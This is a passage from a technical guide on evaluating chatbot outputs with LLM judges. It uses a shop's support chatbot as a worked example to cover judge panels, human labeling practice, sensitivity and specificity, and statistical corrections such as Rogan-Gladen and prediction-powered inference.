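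Jung and colleagues arranged Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo from cheapest to most expensive. Each comparison starts with the cheapest model and moves up until a model's confidence score is high enough. If none is, the system gives no verdict. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials, while GPT-4 Turbo judging every pair never met it. However, the system judged only 55.7% of the pairs, so people would have to decide the rest or leave them out. The agreement guarantee also applies only if new comparisons resemble the labeled ones.

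Disagreement within a panel can be used instead of one judge's confidence to flag verdicts that may be wrong. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the others. Human reviewers' time is therefore better used on the split votes, but a 9% error rate is far too high to treat unanimity as proof. How reliable unanimous verdicts are depends on the task. In Scarinci and colleagues' audit, the expert overturned none of 100 unanimous verdicts and 12 of 300 split ones.

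To catch shared mistakes, the second check needs information the judges didn't have. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases where a panel without reference material is likely to accept a false claim, and sends them to be checked against evidence. The shop could similarly have a program search for the 10% fee in every answer about returns, however many judges passed it.

### Deciding whether to add a judge

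To measure the overlap, the shop needs answers that people have labeled. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 to 300 items, but Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of them. If the shop's judges are wrong on only 10%, it needs a larger sample, because the estimate depends on how often two judges are wrong on the same item.

Suppose people label 300 of the chatbot's answers. Judge A gives the wrong verdict on 30, judge B on 36 and judge C on 45. A and B are both wrong on 15 answers, A and C on 15, and B and C on 18. All three are wrong on 10. For each pair, the correlation is

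$$r_{12} = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two judges' error rates and $p_{12}$ is the share of answers on which both are wrong. For A and B, this is (0.05 − 0.10 × 0.12)/0.0975, or 0.39. The other two pairs come to 0.33 and 0.36. With an average of 0.36, the three judges count as 1.7.

The shop should also count the panel's errors. The majority is wrong whenever at least two judges are, which happens on 28 answers (15 + 15 + 18 − 2 × 10). If the judges' errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 12. Compared with judge A alone, the panel corrects 10 mistakes and introduces 8 new ones. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so based on this sample the shop has no good reason to pay for three judges.

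A less accurate third judge can be more useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose judge D is wrong on 60 answers, but A is also wrong on only 6 of them and B on only 7, including 3 that all three get wrong. A panel of A, B and D is then wrong on 22 answers. It corrects 12 of A's mistakes and introduces 4 new ones. This result is more promising but still needs confirmation on new answers. If the shop tries many combinations, it should use half of the sample to choose the panel and the best single judge, and the other half to compare them.

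The shop needs to count mistakes on good and bad answers separately. If only 30 of the 300 answers are bad and every judge passes the same 20 of them, the panel will miss those 20 under any voting rule. For graded ratings, the shop can subtract the human rating from each judge's rating and correlate the differences. Constant offsets don't affect the correlation, so the shop also has to check the average differences. A wrong human label makes accurate judges appear to share a mistake, so someone should reread the answers that every judge got "wrong" before the shop relies on the correlation.

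If the shop does use three judges for pass/fail verdicts, it can call judge D just for the 36 of the 300 answers on which A and B disagree. This produces the same majority verdicts with 636 calls instead of 900 and saves most of the cost of the third judge.

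## Checking a judge against human labels

The shop needed 300 human labels to find out whether a second or third judge was worth paying for. Poor labels would have made that comparison useless, because they can make an accurate judge look unreliable or hide that a judge misses most failures.

### Who sets the standard

Husain wants a single domain expert to set the standard for the judge. In his guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, he suggests the customer service director for a support chatbot and warns developers against taking the role themselves just because it is convenient. The expert's critiques should be clear enough for a new employee to understand, because some of the critiques will later serve as examples in the judge's prompt. The expert needs all the relevant information on one screen. For the headphones answer, that means the conversation, the order date and the returns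 policy.

With a single expert, there are no disagreements to settle. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?*, another article on Husain's site, acknowledges that companies working across several fields or cultures may need more labelers, who should measure their agreement with kappa. If they can't agree on a label, one person still makes the final decision, according to *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (2025), notes on an evaluation course.

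According to Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge*, one expert is good enough to start with, but the judge will inherit that person's biases. Two experts can reveal disagreements, and three can settle them by majority vote. The guide also recommends 30 labels from an expert over 300 from non-experts. Favoring label quality is sensible, but 30 labels are too few to measure how well a judge catches failures.

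Other researchers treat disagreement as information about the task. Suppose two managers disagree about whether "you can return them" also covers an opened box. A third manager's vote would produce a label but hide that the answer is unclear. With a single expert, the disagreement would never appear in the data. In HealthBench, a single physician's labels would have made the borderline answers look as clear as the rest.

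The shop can combine the two approaches. The customer service director labels everything, and a colleague independently labels 50 of the same answers. If their labels differ because one of them overlooked a sentence, they correct the label. If they read the criterion differently, they rewrite the criterion and label the affected answers again. If they still disagree, the director decides and writes down the rule. The shop should keep both people's original labels, because they show how well a person does the judge's task.

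### Criteria change as people grade

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) describe EvalGen, a tool they built to help people write criteria and automated checks for LLM outputs. They noticed that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also helps them work out their criteria. They called this "criteria drift". Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

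The director might pass the first ten answers that omit the fee, then read a complaint from a customer who felt cheated and start failing such answers. A judge that consistently applied the later, stricter standard would then appear to get the early answers wrong.

Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals*, recommend reading examples before writing a detailed rubric, because reviewers who work through a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it. They suggest starting with about 100 varied conversations and reviewing at least the first 30 without an AI model's suggestions, since these could bias the reviewer. The reviewer can stop when new conversations no longer reveal new kinds of failure.

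A judge's mistakes can also reveal unclear criteria. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models apply a checklist of 21 yes/no questions to 38 research papers that experts had already assessed. On one question, the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time. After the researchers replaced vague terms, split two-part questions, and removed questions that depended on the answer to another, the models agreed more with the experts. But the experts had used the old wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also agree more with one another under the new wording.

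The shop should settle the wording before anyone labels the final test cases. If the wording changes after that, someone has to review the old labels.

### Drawing and splitting the sample

Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labeled examples for each type of failure that needs an LLM judge. They divide them into three parts:

- 10% to 20% can appear as examples in the judge's prompt.
- 40% to 45% are for tuning, which means finding the judge's mistakes and improving the prompt.
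- The remaining 40% to 45% are for one final test.

They also want 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both the tuning and the test set, where possible. Each set then needs at least 60 examples. Since each set gets 45% of the total, that takes at least 134 examples. A total of 100 would put only 45 in each set.

With 200 examples, half passes and half failures, the shop could use 20 for the prompt, 90 for tuning and 90 for testing. If 10% of the chatbot's answers fail, the director would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen answers to find the 100 failures.

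The shop can find failures faster by looking where they are likely, for example in conversations that led to a complaint. It can also have a model write difficult customer questions, as Husain suggests, but the answers have to come from the chatbot itself. Otherwise the judge would be tested on mistakes that the chatbot may never make.

The judge under test shouldn't be used to select failures for the test set. If it can't detect missing fees, it won't select answers with that fault. The test set will then contain mostly failures the judge can detect, which will make its results look better than they should.

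A sample with extra failures doesn't resemble ordinary conversations, so exact agreement and kappa calculated from it don't describe everyday use. The judge's separate results on good and bad answers are still meaningful, as long as the selected failures resemble the usual ones. The shop will need those results later to correct the judge's reported pass rate.

Similar answers should go in the same part of the split. If the judge's prompt contains one answer about opened headphones and the test set contains nine near copies, the judge can do well just by matching the example. The shop can examine the tuning cases as often as it likes, but it should look at the test results only once. If it rewrites the prompt in response to those results, it needs new test cases.

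### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe how a pass/fail judge performs:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{good answers that the judge passes}}{\text{all good answers}}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{bad answers that the judge fails}}{\text{all bad answers}}$$

Some teams count a failure as the positive verdict, which swaps the two names, so a report should state which verdict is positive.

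Suppose the shop's test set has 70 good answers and 20 bad ones. The judge passes 63 of the good answers and fails 16 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. Its exact agreement with the director is 79 out of 90, or 88%, which mostly reflects its performance on the good answers.

The specificity is very uncertain because it comes from 20 cases. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

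$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With the same specificity of 80%, the interval narrows slowly as the number of failures grows:

| Failures in the test set | Failures caught | 95% interval for specificity |
|---|---|---|
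| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

With only 20 failures, the judge might miss anywhere from 8% to 42% of bad answers. Even if it caught all 20, the interval for its catch rate would still extend down to 84%. If another judge caught 18 of the 20, the shop would have no good evidence that it was better. The interval for sensitivity is narrower, from 81% to 95%, because it is based on 70 cases.

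### When more than one label is reasonable

These calculations treat every human label as correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study outputs for which the same person would accept more than one label, which can happen when context is missing or the criterion is vague. For example, a comment may be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another.

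The usual method is forced choice, in which each rater must pick one label. Raters who find both labels reasonable have to break the tie, and people and models may do so differently. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask for a response set, which contains every label the rater finds reasonable.

Suppose many people label the headphones answer for whether it tells the customer that she can return an opened product. The shop also asks two judges many times, both for a single verdict and for every verdict they consider reasonable:

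| | Only "pass" is reasonable | Only "fail" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "pass" if forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge X | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge Y | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% |

Judge X and people agree on which verdicts are reasonable for an answer. When both are reasonable but only one is allowed, judge X always chooses "fail", while three quarters of people choose "pass". Comparing majority labels counts this as an error by judge X. Judge Y never rates both verdicts as reasonable, but its forced choices match people's perfectly.

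Forced choices alone can't show how many people find both verdicts reasonable. With a 70% pass rate, that share could be 40%, zero, or anything in between. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task instructions specify what raters should do when more than one label fits.

To fix this, they compare how often each label appears in the response sets. In the example, "pass" is in 80% of people's sets and "fail" is in 60%. Judge X has the same percentages, so its squared error is zero. Judge Y has 70% and 30%, so its squared error is (0.8 − 0.7)² + (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.10.

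The difference affects what the shop does with the answer. Suppose it wants to review every answer that at least half of people could reasonably fail. The headphones answer qualifies, because 60% of people's sets include "fail". Judge X would send it for review, but judge Y wouldn't.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. They asked each model about every item ten times in both formats. The models differed greatly in how they handled ambiguous cases. When rating the fluency of summaries, a model that had chosen the negative label would also accept the positive one with a probability between 0.10 and 0.53, depending on the model.

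On a toxicity task, the researchers first compared forced choices, the usual method, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges while Mistral Small ranked seventh. When they used response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first. Claude's decisions about which outputs to block were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were.

However, the existing datasets contained only forced choices, not human response sets, so the researchers had to assume how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They tried values in the range they had measured for the models. The experiment shows how badly forced choice can mislead a team, but it doesn't establish that Mistral Small was the best toxicity judge, which the researchers could have settled by asking people directly which labels they would accept.

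### What this means for pass/fail labels

Pass/fail labels work well when the instructions say how to resolve ambiguous cases, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend writing such instructions wherever possible. Husain wants something similar from an expert. If the director decides that a general "yes, you can return them" covers an opened box, both people and judges can apply that rule instead of guessing.

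If no rule can cover every case, raters need a way to express doubt. The shop could offer "pass", "fail" and "either is reasonable", and tell raters exactly when to use the last option. The judge's final verdict can still be pass or fail, because the shop can decide afterwards how to count "either is reasonable". It might count it as a fail when the issue is money and as a pass when the issue is tone.

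This takes raters more effort, but the shop doesn't have to relabel everything. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items with both kinds of label were enough to estimate how people choose when unsure, and that judges selected using this estimate were almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, they recommend comparing the full distribution of human labels with the judge's, rather than using only the majority label. That worked nearly as well as response sets until they assumed that about 20% to 30% of people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

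The shop should report sensitivity and specificity both with and without the doubtful answers. Leaving those answers out makes the judge look better because they are the hardest to label, but including them with forced labels can penalize the judge for disagreeing with an arbitrary choice.

### Whether a judge can replace a human rater

Even with good labels, it is hard to know whether 88% agreement is enough, because another person might not have done any better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual people. Their test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 labeled outputs:

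1. Leave out one rater. For each output, calculate the share of the other raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the rater left out.
2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as the rater's. Give the rater a point if the rater's share is at least as high as the judge's. Both get a point for a tie.
3. Average the points over all the outputs. Call the judge's average $\rho^f$ and the rater's $\rho^h$.
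4. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a margin in the judge's favor.
5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the significance threshold for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the share of raters against whom the judge passed. If it is at least half, the judge may replace a human rater.

The margin $\varepsilon$ is there because a judge is much cheaper than a person, so a slightly worse judge may still be worth using. Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most.

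With three raters and pass/fail labels, the judge and any one rater tie except in two situations. The rater does better when all three raters agree and the judge disagrees with them. The judge does better when it agrees with the other two raters and this rater does not.

Suppose three trained support agents, Ana, Ben and Carla, label 100 answers. On 12 answers, the judge disagrees with all three. It sides with the other two against Ana on 14 answers, against Ben on 8 and against Carla on 2:

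| Rater left out | Judge does better | Rater does better | $\rho^h - \rho^f$ | p-value, ε = 0.15 | p-value, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 12 | −0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.011 |
| Ben | 8 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Carla | 2 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. With a margin of 0.15, the judge passes against Ana and Ben, so it wins against two thirds of the raters and may replace one. With a margin of 0.10, it passes against none of them. The shop should therefore choose the margin before it sees the results. The judge can also pass the test while being clearly worse than Carla.

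Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. The result often depended on the criterion. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on color but struggled with shape, so a judge that passes on one criterion, such as tone, may still fail on another, such as accuracy.

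The test also depends on the raters, since a judge can easily outperform careless ones. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the raters agree with one another. If only one expert is available, they suggest checking whether the judge matches the expert more closely than non-experts do. That version is also too easy to pass if the non-experts label poorly.

When failures are rare, a judge can also pass the test without catching any of them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all fail the same 6 of 100 answers. A judge that passes every answer disagrees with them on only those 6, so $\rho^h - \rho^f$ is at most 0.06 for any rater. With a margin of 0.15, the judge passes the test against all three people. Similarly, in a dataset of news summaries, raters gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and the small model Mistral 7B passed on that criterion because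 it also gave mostly top scores. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's across the dataset's four criteria. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. Using a test set with plenty of failures also helps.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that doesn't require the same people to label every output. The test repeatedly draws random samples of outputs, takes three human labels for each output, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It then compares agreement before and after the replacement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

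Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of the 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

One image dataset had independent correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha. In their simulations, a judge that guessed at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

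### Baselines that never read the answer

A judge should at least do better than a rule that never looks at the output. Rao and Callison-Burch included two such rules in their comparison of LLM judges and decision models. For HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, the rule always gave the same rating. For LFQA, a set of answers to everyday questions, it knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. The table shows how often each matched the human label exactly:

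| | HelpSteer2 | LFQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that never reads the output | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.2% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.6% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.8% | 65.0% |
| Jev | 48.6% | 68.7% |
| Decider | 63.1% | 69.5% |

On HelpSteer2, giving every answer the same rating beat all three LLM judges. The only judge in the table to beat this baseline was Perplexity's Decider, whose training data included HelpSteer2's labels. On LFQA, no judge differed significantly from a rule based only on who wrote the answer. Without these baselines, Jev's 68.7% might have looked like respectable evidence that it can assess answers.

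Despite this result, the three LLM judges and Jev had some ability to tell better replies from worse ones, though they often chose the wrong level. Their average weighted kappa with the human labels on HelpSteer2 was 0.31, whereas a constant rating has a kappa of zero.

For the shop, the simplest baseline is to pass everything, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Passing 80% of answers at random would give about 80% and 20%. The two numbers add up to about 100% for any rule whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, so a useful judge needs a sum clearly above 100%. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a sum of 170%.

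The shop should also try rules that use superficial clues, such as passing every answer above a certain length or every answer from the newer version of the chatbot. It can choose the length cut-off using the tuning cases, then compare the rule with the judge on the test cases. If the length rule does as well as the judge, the test gives the shop no reason to pay for the judge. The labels may also be part of the problem, because the director may have been passing long answers without reading them closely.

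## Correcting a judge's scores and noticing when they shift

A judge's mistakes usually make the measured pass rate wrong, and judging more answers doesn't fix this. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, so it passes 95% of good answers but also 30% of bad ones. If 615 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes about 584 of those and about 116 of the 385 bad ones, giving a pass rate of 70% instead of 61.5%.

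### Working back to the true pass rate

If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the judge's expected pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

For the shop, this is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40/0.65, or 61.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

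The raw rate can also be too low. This judge's two kinds of error cancel when 86% of answers are good. At a true rate of 50% it reports 62.5%, and at 95% it reports about 92%. The raw rate also understates improvement. If the true rate rises by 10 points, the reported rate rises by only 6.5, because the judge's errors multiply every difference by the factor in the denominator (0.65). If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to quality, this factor, called Youden's J, is zero and no correction is possible.

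### How certain the corrected rate is

The shop knows the judge's error rates only from labeled examples, which adds uncertainty. With $n$ judged answers, $m_1$ labeled good answers and $m_0$ labeled bad ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

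Here are the resulting 95% intervals when the judge passes 70% of 500 answers, without the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add:

| Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 66% to 74% |
| Corrected, with error rates known exactly | 55% to 68% |
| Corrected, from 100 good and 100 bad labeled answers | 52% to 71% |
| Corrected, from 80 good and 20 bad labeled answers | 47% to 76% |

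The raw interval is the narrowest and misses the true rate of 61.5%.

In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. This is unusually favorable because the corrected pass rate is zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. The shop would need about 360 labels, even with unlimited judging.

The best split of labels between good and bad answers depends on the pass rate. If nearly all answers are good, the judge's mistakes on good answers affect the reported pass rate most, so the shop should label mostly good answers. To find out how many failures the judge catches, it would need to label mostly bad answers instead. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

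Sometimes the shop would do better to ignore the judge and report the share of good answers in a random labeled sample. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the corrected judge's estimate can be more precise than one from the labels alone. At 90%, it is more precise only for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

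### Combining human labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It takes the judge's average score on the unlabeled answers and subtracts its average error on the labeled ones. If the judge passes 70% of the unlabeled answers, and its pass rate on the labeled ones is 8 points higher than the human pass rate, the estimate is 62%.

A refined version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

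$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{\text{unlabeled}} - \bar{J}_{\text{labeled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average human verdict and each $\bar{J}$ is an average judge verdict. With $\lambda = 0$ the judge has no influence, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula is the plain version. Software chooses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. A poor judge gets a $\lambda$ close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

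Suppose the shop's director labels 200 randomly chosen answers, and the judge also assesses either 300 others or an unlimited number. With the same error rates as before, the margins of error in percentage points are:

| Method | 300 others | Unlimited others |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.7 | ±6.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±10.7 | ±7.1 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±7.3 | ±5.2 |
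| PPI++ | ±5.7 | ±4.9 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's mistakes, even though the share of good answers among the labels is itself an estimate of the pass rate.

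That extra information helps only if the labeled answers are a random sample of the ones being evaluated, in which case the shop can use PPI++. If the shop has deliberately added failures to its labeled set, prediction-powered inference gives a biased result. The shop can then use the Rogan-Gladen correction, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled answers as on the ones being evaluated. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues where 50% of the evaluated answers were good, the correction stayed unbiased as the share of good answers in the labeled set varied from 25% to 75%.

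### When the judge treats two systems differently

A judge's error rates on one system may not hold for another, and correcting scores with the wrong rates can make a comparison worse. Suppose two versions of the chatbot both have a true pass rate of 80%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% for both. Its specificity is 70% for the old version but only 50% for the new one, whose wrong answers are more fluent. The judge passes 82% of the old version's answers and 86% of the new one's. If the shop corrects both scores with the old version's error rates, it gets 80% and 86.2%. The correction increases the false gain from 4 points to more than 6 because it divides the gap by 0.65.

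Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go with real models. Two judges assessed answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
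|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranks the wrong model first with high confidence. Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ ranks the models correctly but overestimates the lead, and its interval excludes the true value.

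Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, along with an interval for the difference in J. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify correcting both systems with the same error rates. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically level. The shop should label a random sample from each version it compares. If J is low for either version, the shop should make a weaker claim or none.

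### Correcting graded ratings

Prediction-powered inference works the same way for ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose the judge rates 1,000 answers and the director rates a random 40 of them. On those 40, the director averages 3.5 and the judge averages 4.0. On the other 960, the judge averages 4.2. The plain method subtracts the judge's excess of 0.5 from 4.2 and gets 3.7.

If both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.7, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.67. The estimate is then 3.5 + 0.67 × 0.2 = 3.63, with a margin of error of about 0.23. With the 40 human ratings alone, the margin would be 0.31, and the director would have to rate about 75 answers to bring it down to 0.23.

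The Rogan-Gladen correction also works for graded scales, but it needs the probability of each judge rating given each human rating, which means 20 separate probabilities for five levels. It estimates how many answers belong at each level as well as the average. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers rated on six levels by a judge that favored the middle. The judge rated about 312 papers "weak accept", where 250 belonged. A correction based on 200 labels reduced the estimate to about 265. Lee and colleagues recommend merging levels that rarely occur.

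A judge's scores can still need correction when they agree closely with people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between conditions that were equal. With five-point ratings, tests on raw judge scores gave the most false positives when weighted kappa or the ICC was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect agreement. The false-positive rate returned to normal only above 0.99. One likely reason is that a judge with little random error has consistent biases, so a slight preference for one condition's style can produce a statistically significant difference.

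Arawjo adapted nine common significance tests to prediction-powered inference and put them in evalstats, a free software package. The package requires a random sample of at least 15 human labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label is as informative as about 1.5 labels would be without the judge.

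### The most that correction can save

Even unlimited judging has a limited effect on the number of human labels needed. If $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human verdicts, PPI++ makes each label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method can do better for pass/fail verdicts. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate at judging than the tested model is at its task. Debiasing can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

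For example, a model might answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge might give the correct verdict on 900 of the 1,000 answers. Even if the judge fails all 100 wrong answers, it must also fail 100 correct ones, so only half of the answers it fails are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is then 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

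The result rests on several assumptions:

- Human and judge verdicts are both pass/fail. If the judge gives a probability instead, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for PPI++.
- People label a random sample.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions or answers.
- The judge agrees with the correct verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers are correct.

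The last condition is meant to describe a judge no more capable than the model, which makes sense if judging a task is about as hard as doing it. But it can also hold for a very capable judge on an easy test. If the shop's chatbot passes 98% of its regression tests, a judge with 97% agreement can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

The savings can be larger when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the maximum savings factor rises from two to four. In practice, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw a factor above two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, pass/fail judging gave a factor above two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the factor was always below two with GPT-4 as the judge.

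### Putting labeled examples in the prompt

Human labels can also improve the judge itself. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on RiceChem, a dataset in which people graded 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions on 27 pass/fail criteria. Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct verdict in 78.0% of 819 held-out cases without examples, and in 80.7% with five labeled examples in the prompt. The examples were balanced between "met" and "unmet" so that their proportions wouldn't bias the judge toward either verdict.

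The examples corrected 54 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong. Several verdicts came from the same student's answer, so they weren't independent. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test the gain for significance and present it as a description of this sample. A small model that other researchers had trained on the dataset reached 86.8%.

Examples that improve the judge also change its error rates. The shop has to measure those again afterwards.

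### Judges with the same correlation and very different scores

Judges can differ most in how strict they are. Sunkavalli measured strictness and halo in the same experiment, with 2,377 essays in all, and registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data. The Brazilian essays had human scores from 0 to 1,000.

On the Brazilian essays, all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. Yet on average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick had the same correlation, 0.53, but their average scores were about 149 points apart. Correlation can't detect these differences because it measures each score relative to that rater's own average, which removes any constant offset.

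Trained people differ much less than the judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages were about 1% of the scale apart, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will usually have a wider range than two raters, but even when measured by standard deviation, the judges varied 8 to 15 times as much.

Anchors are outputs with trusted human scores, which a builder can use to estimate and remove a judge's offset. Subtracting the average difference on the anchors is the plain version of prediction-powered inference, applied here to individual scores as well as to averages. Sunkavalli tested this on essays that weren't among the anchors:

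| Correction | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average offset, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Average offset, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Average offset, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Straight-line adjustment, 100 anchors | 154 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 10 anchors, and using 30 to 100 makes the estimated offset more reliable. The remaining error comes mainly from disagreement about particular essays, which a constant offset can't remove. Some may also come from the human scores, which were taken from essay-correction websites that gave only one score per essay.

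Scoring errors matter most when there is a pass mark. With a threshold of 600 points, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against their human scores. Correction with 100 anchors cut that to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

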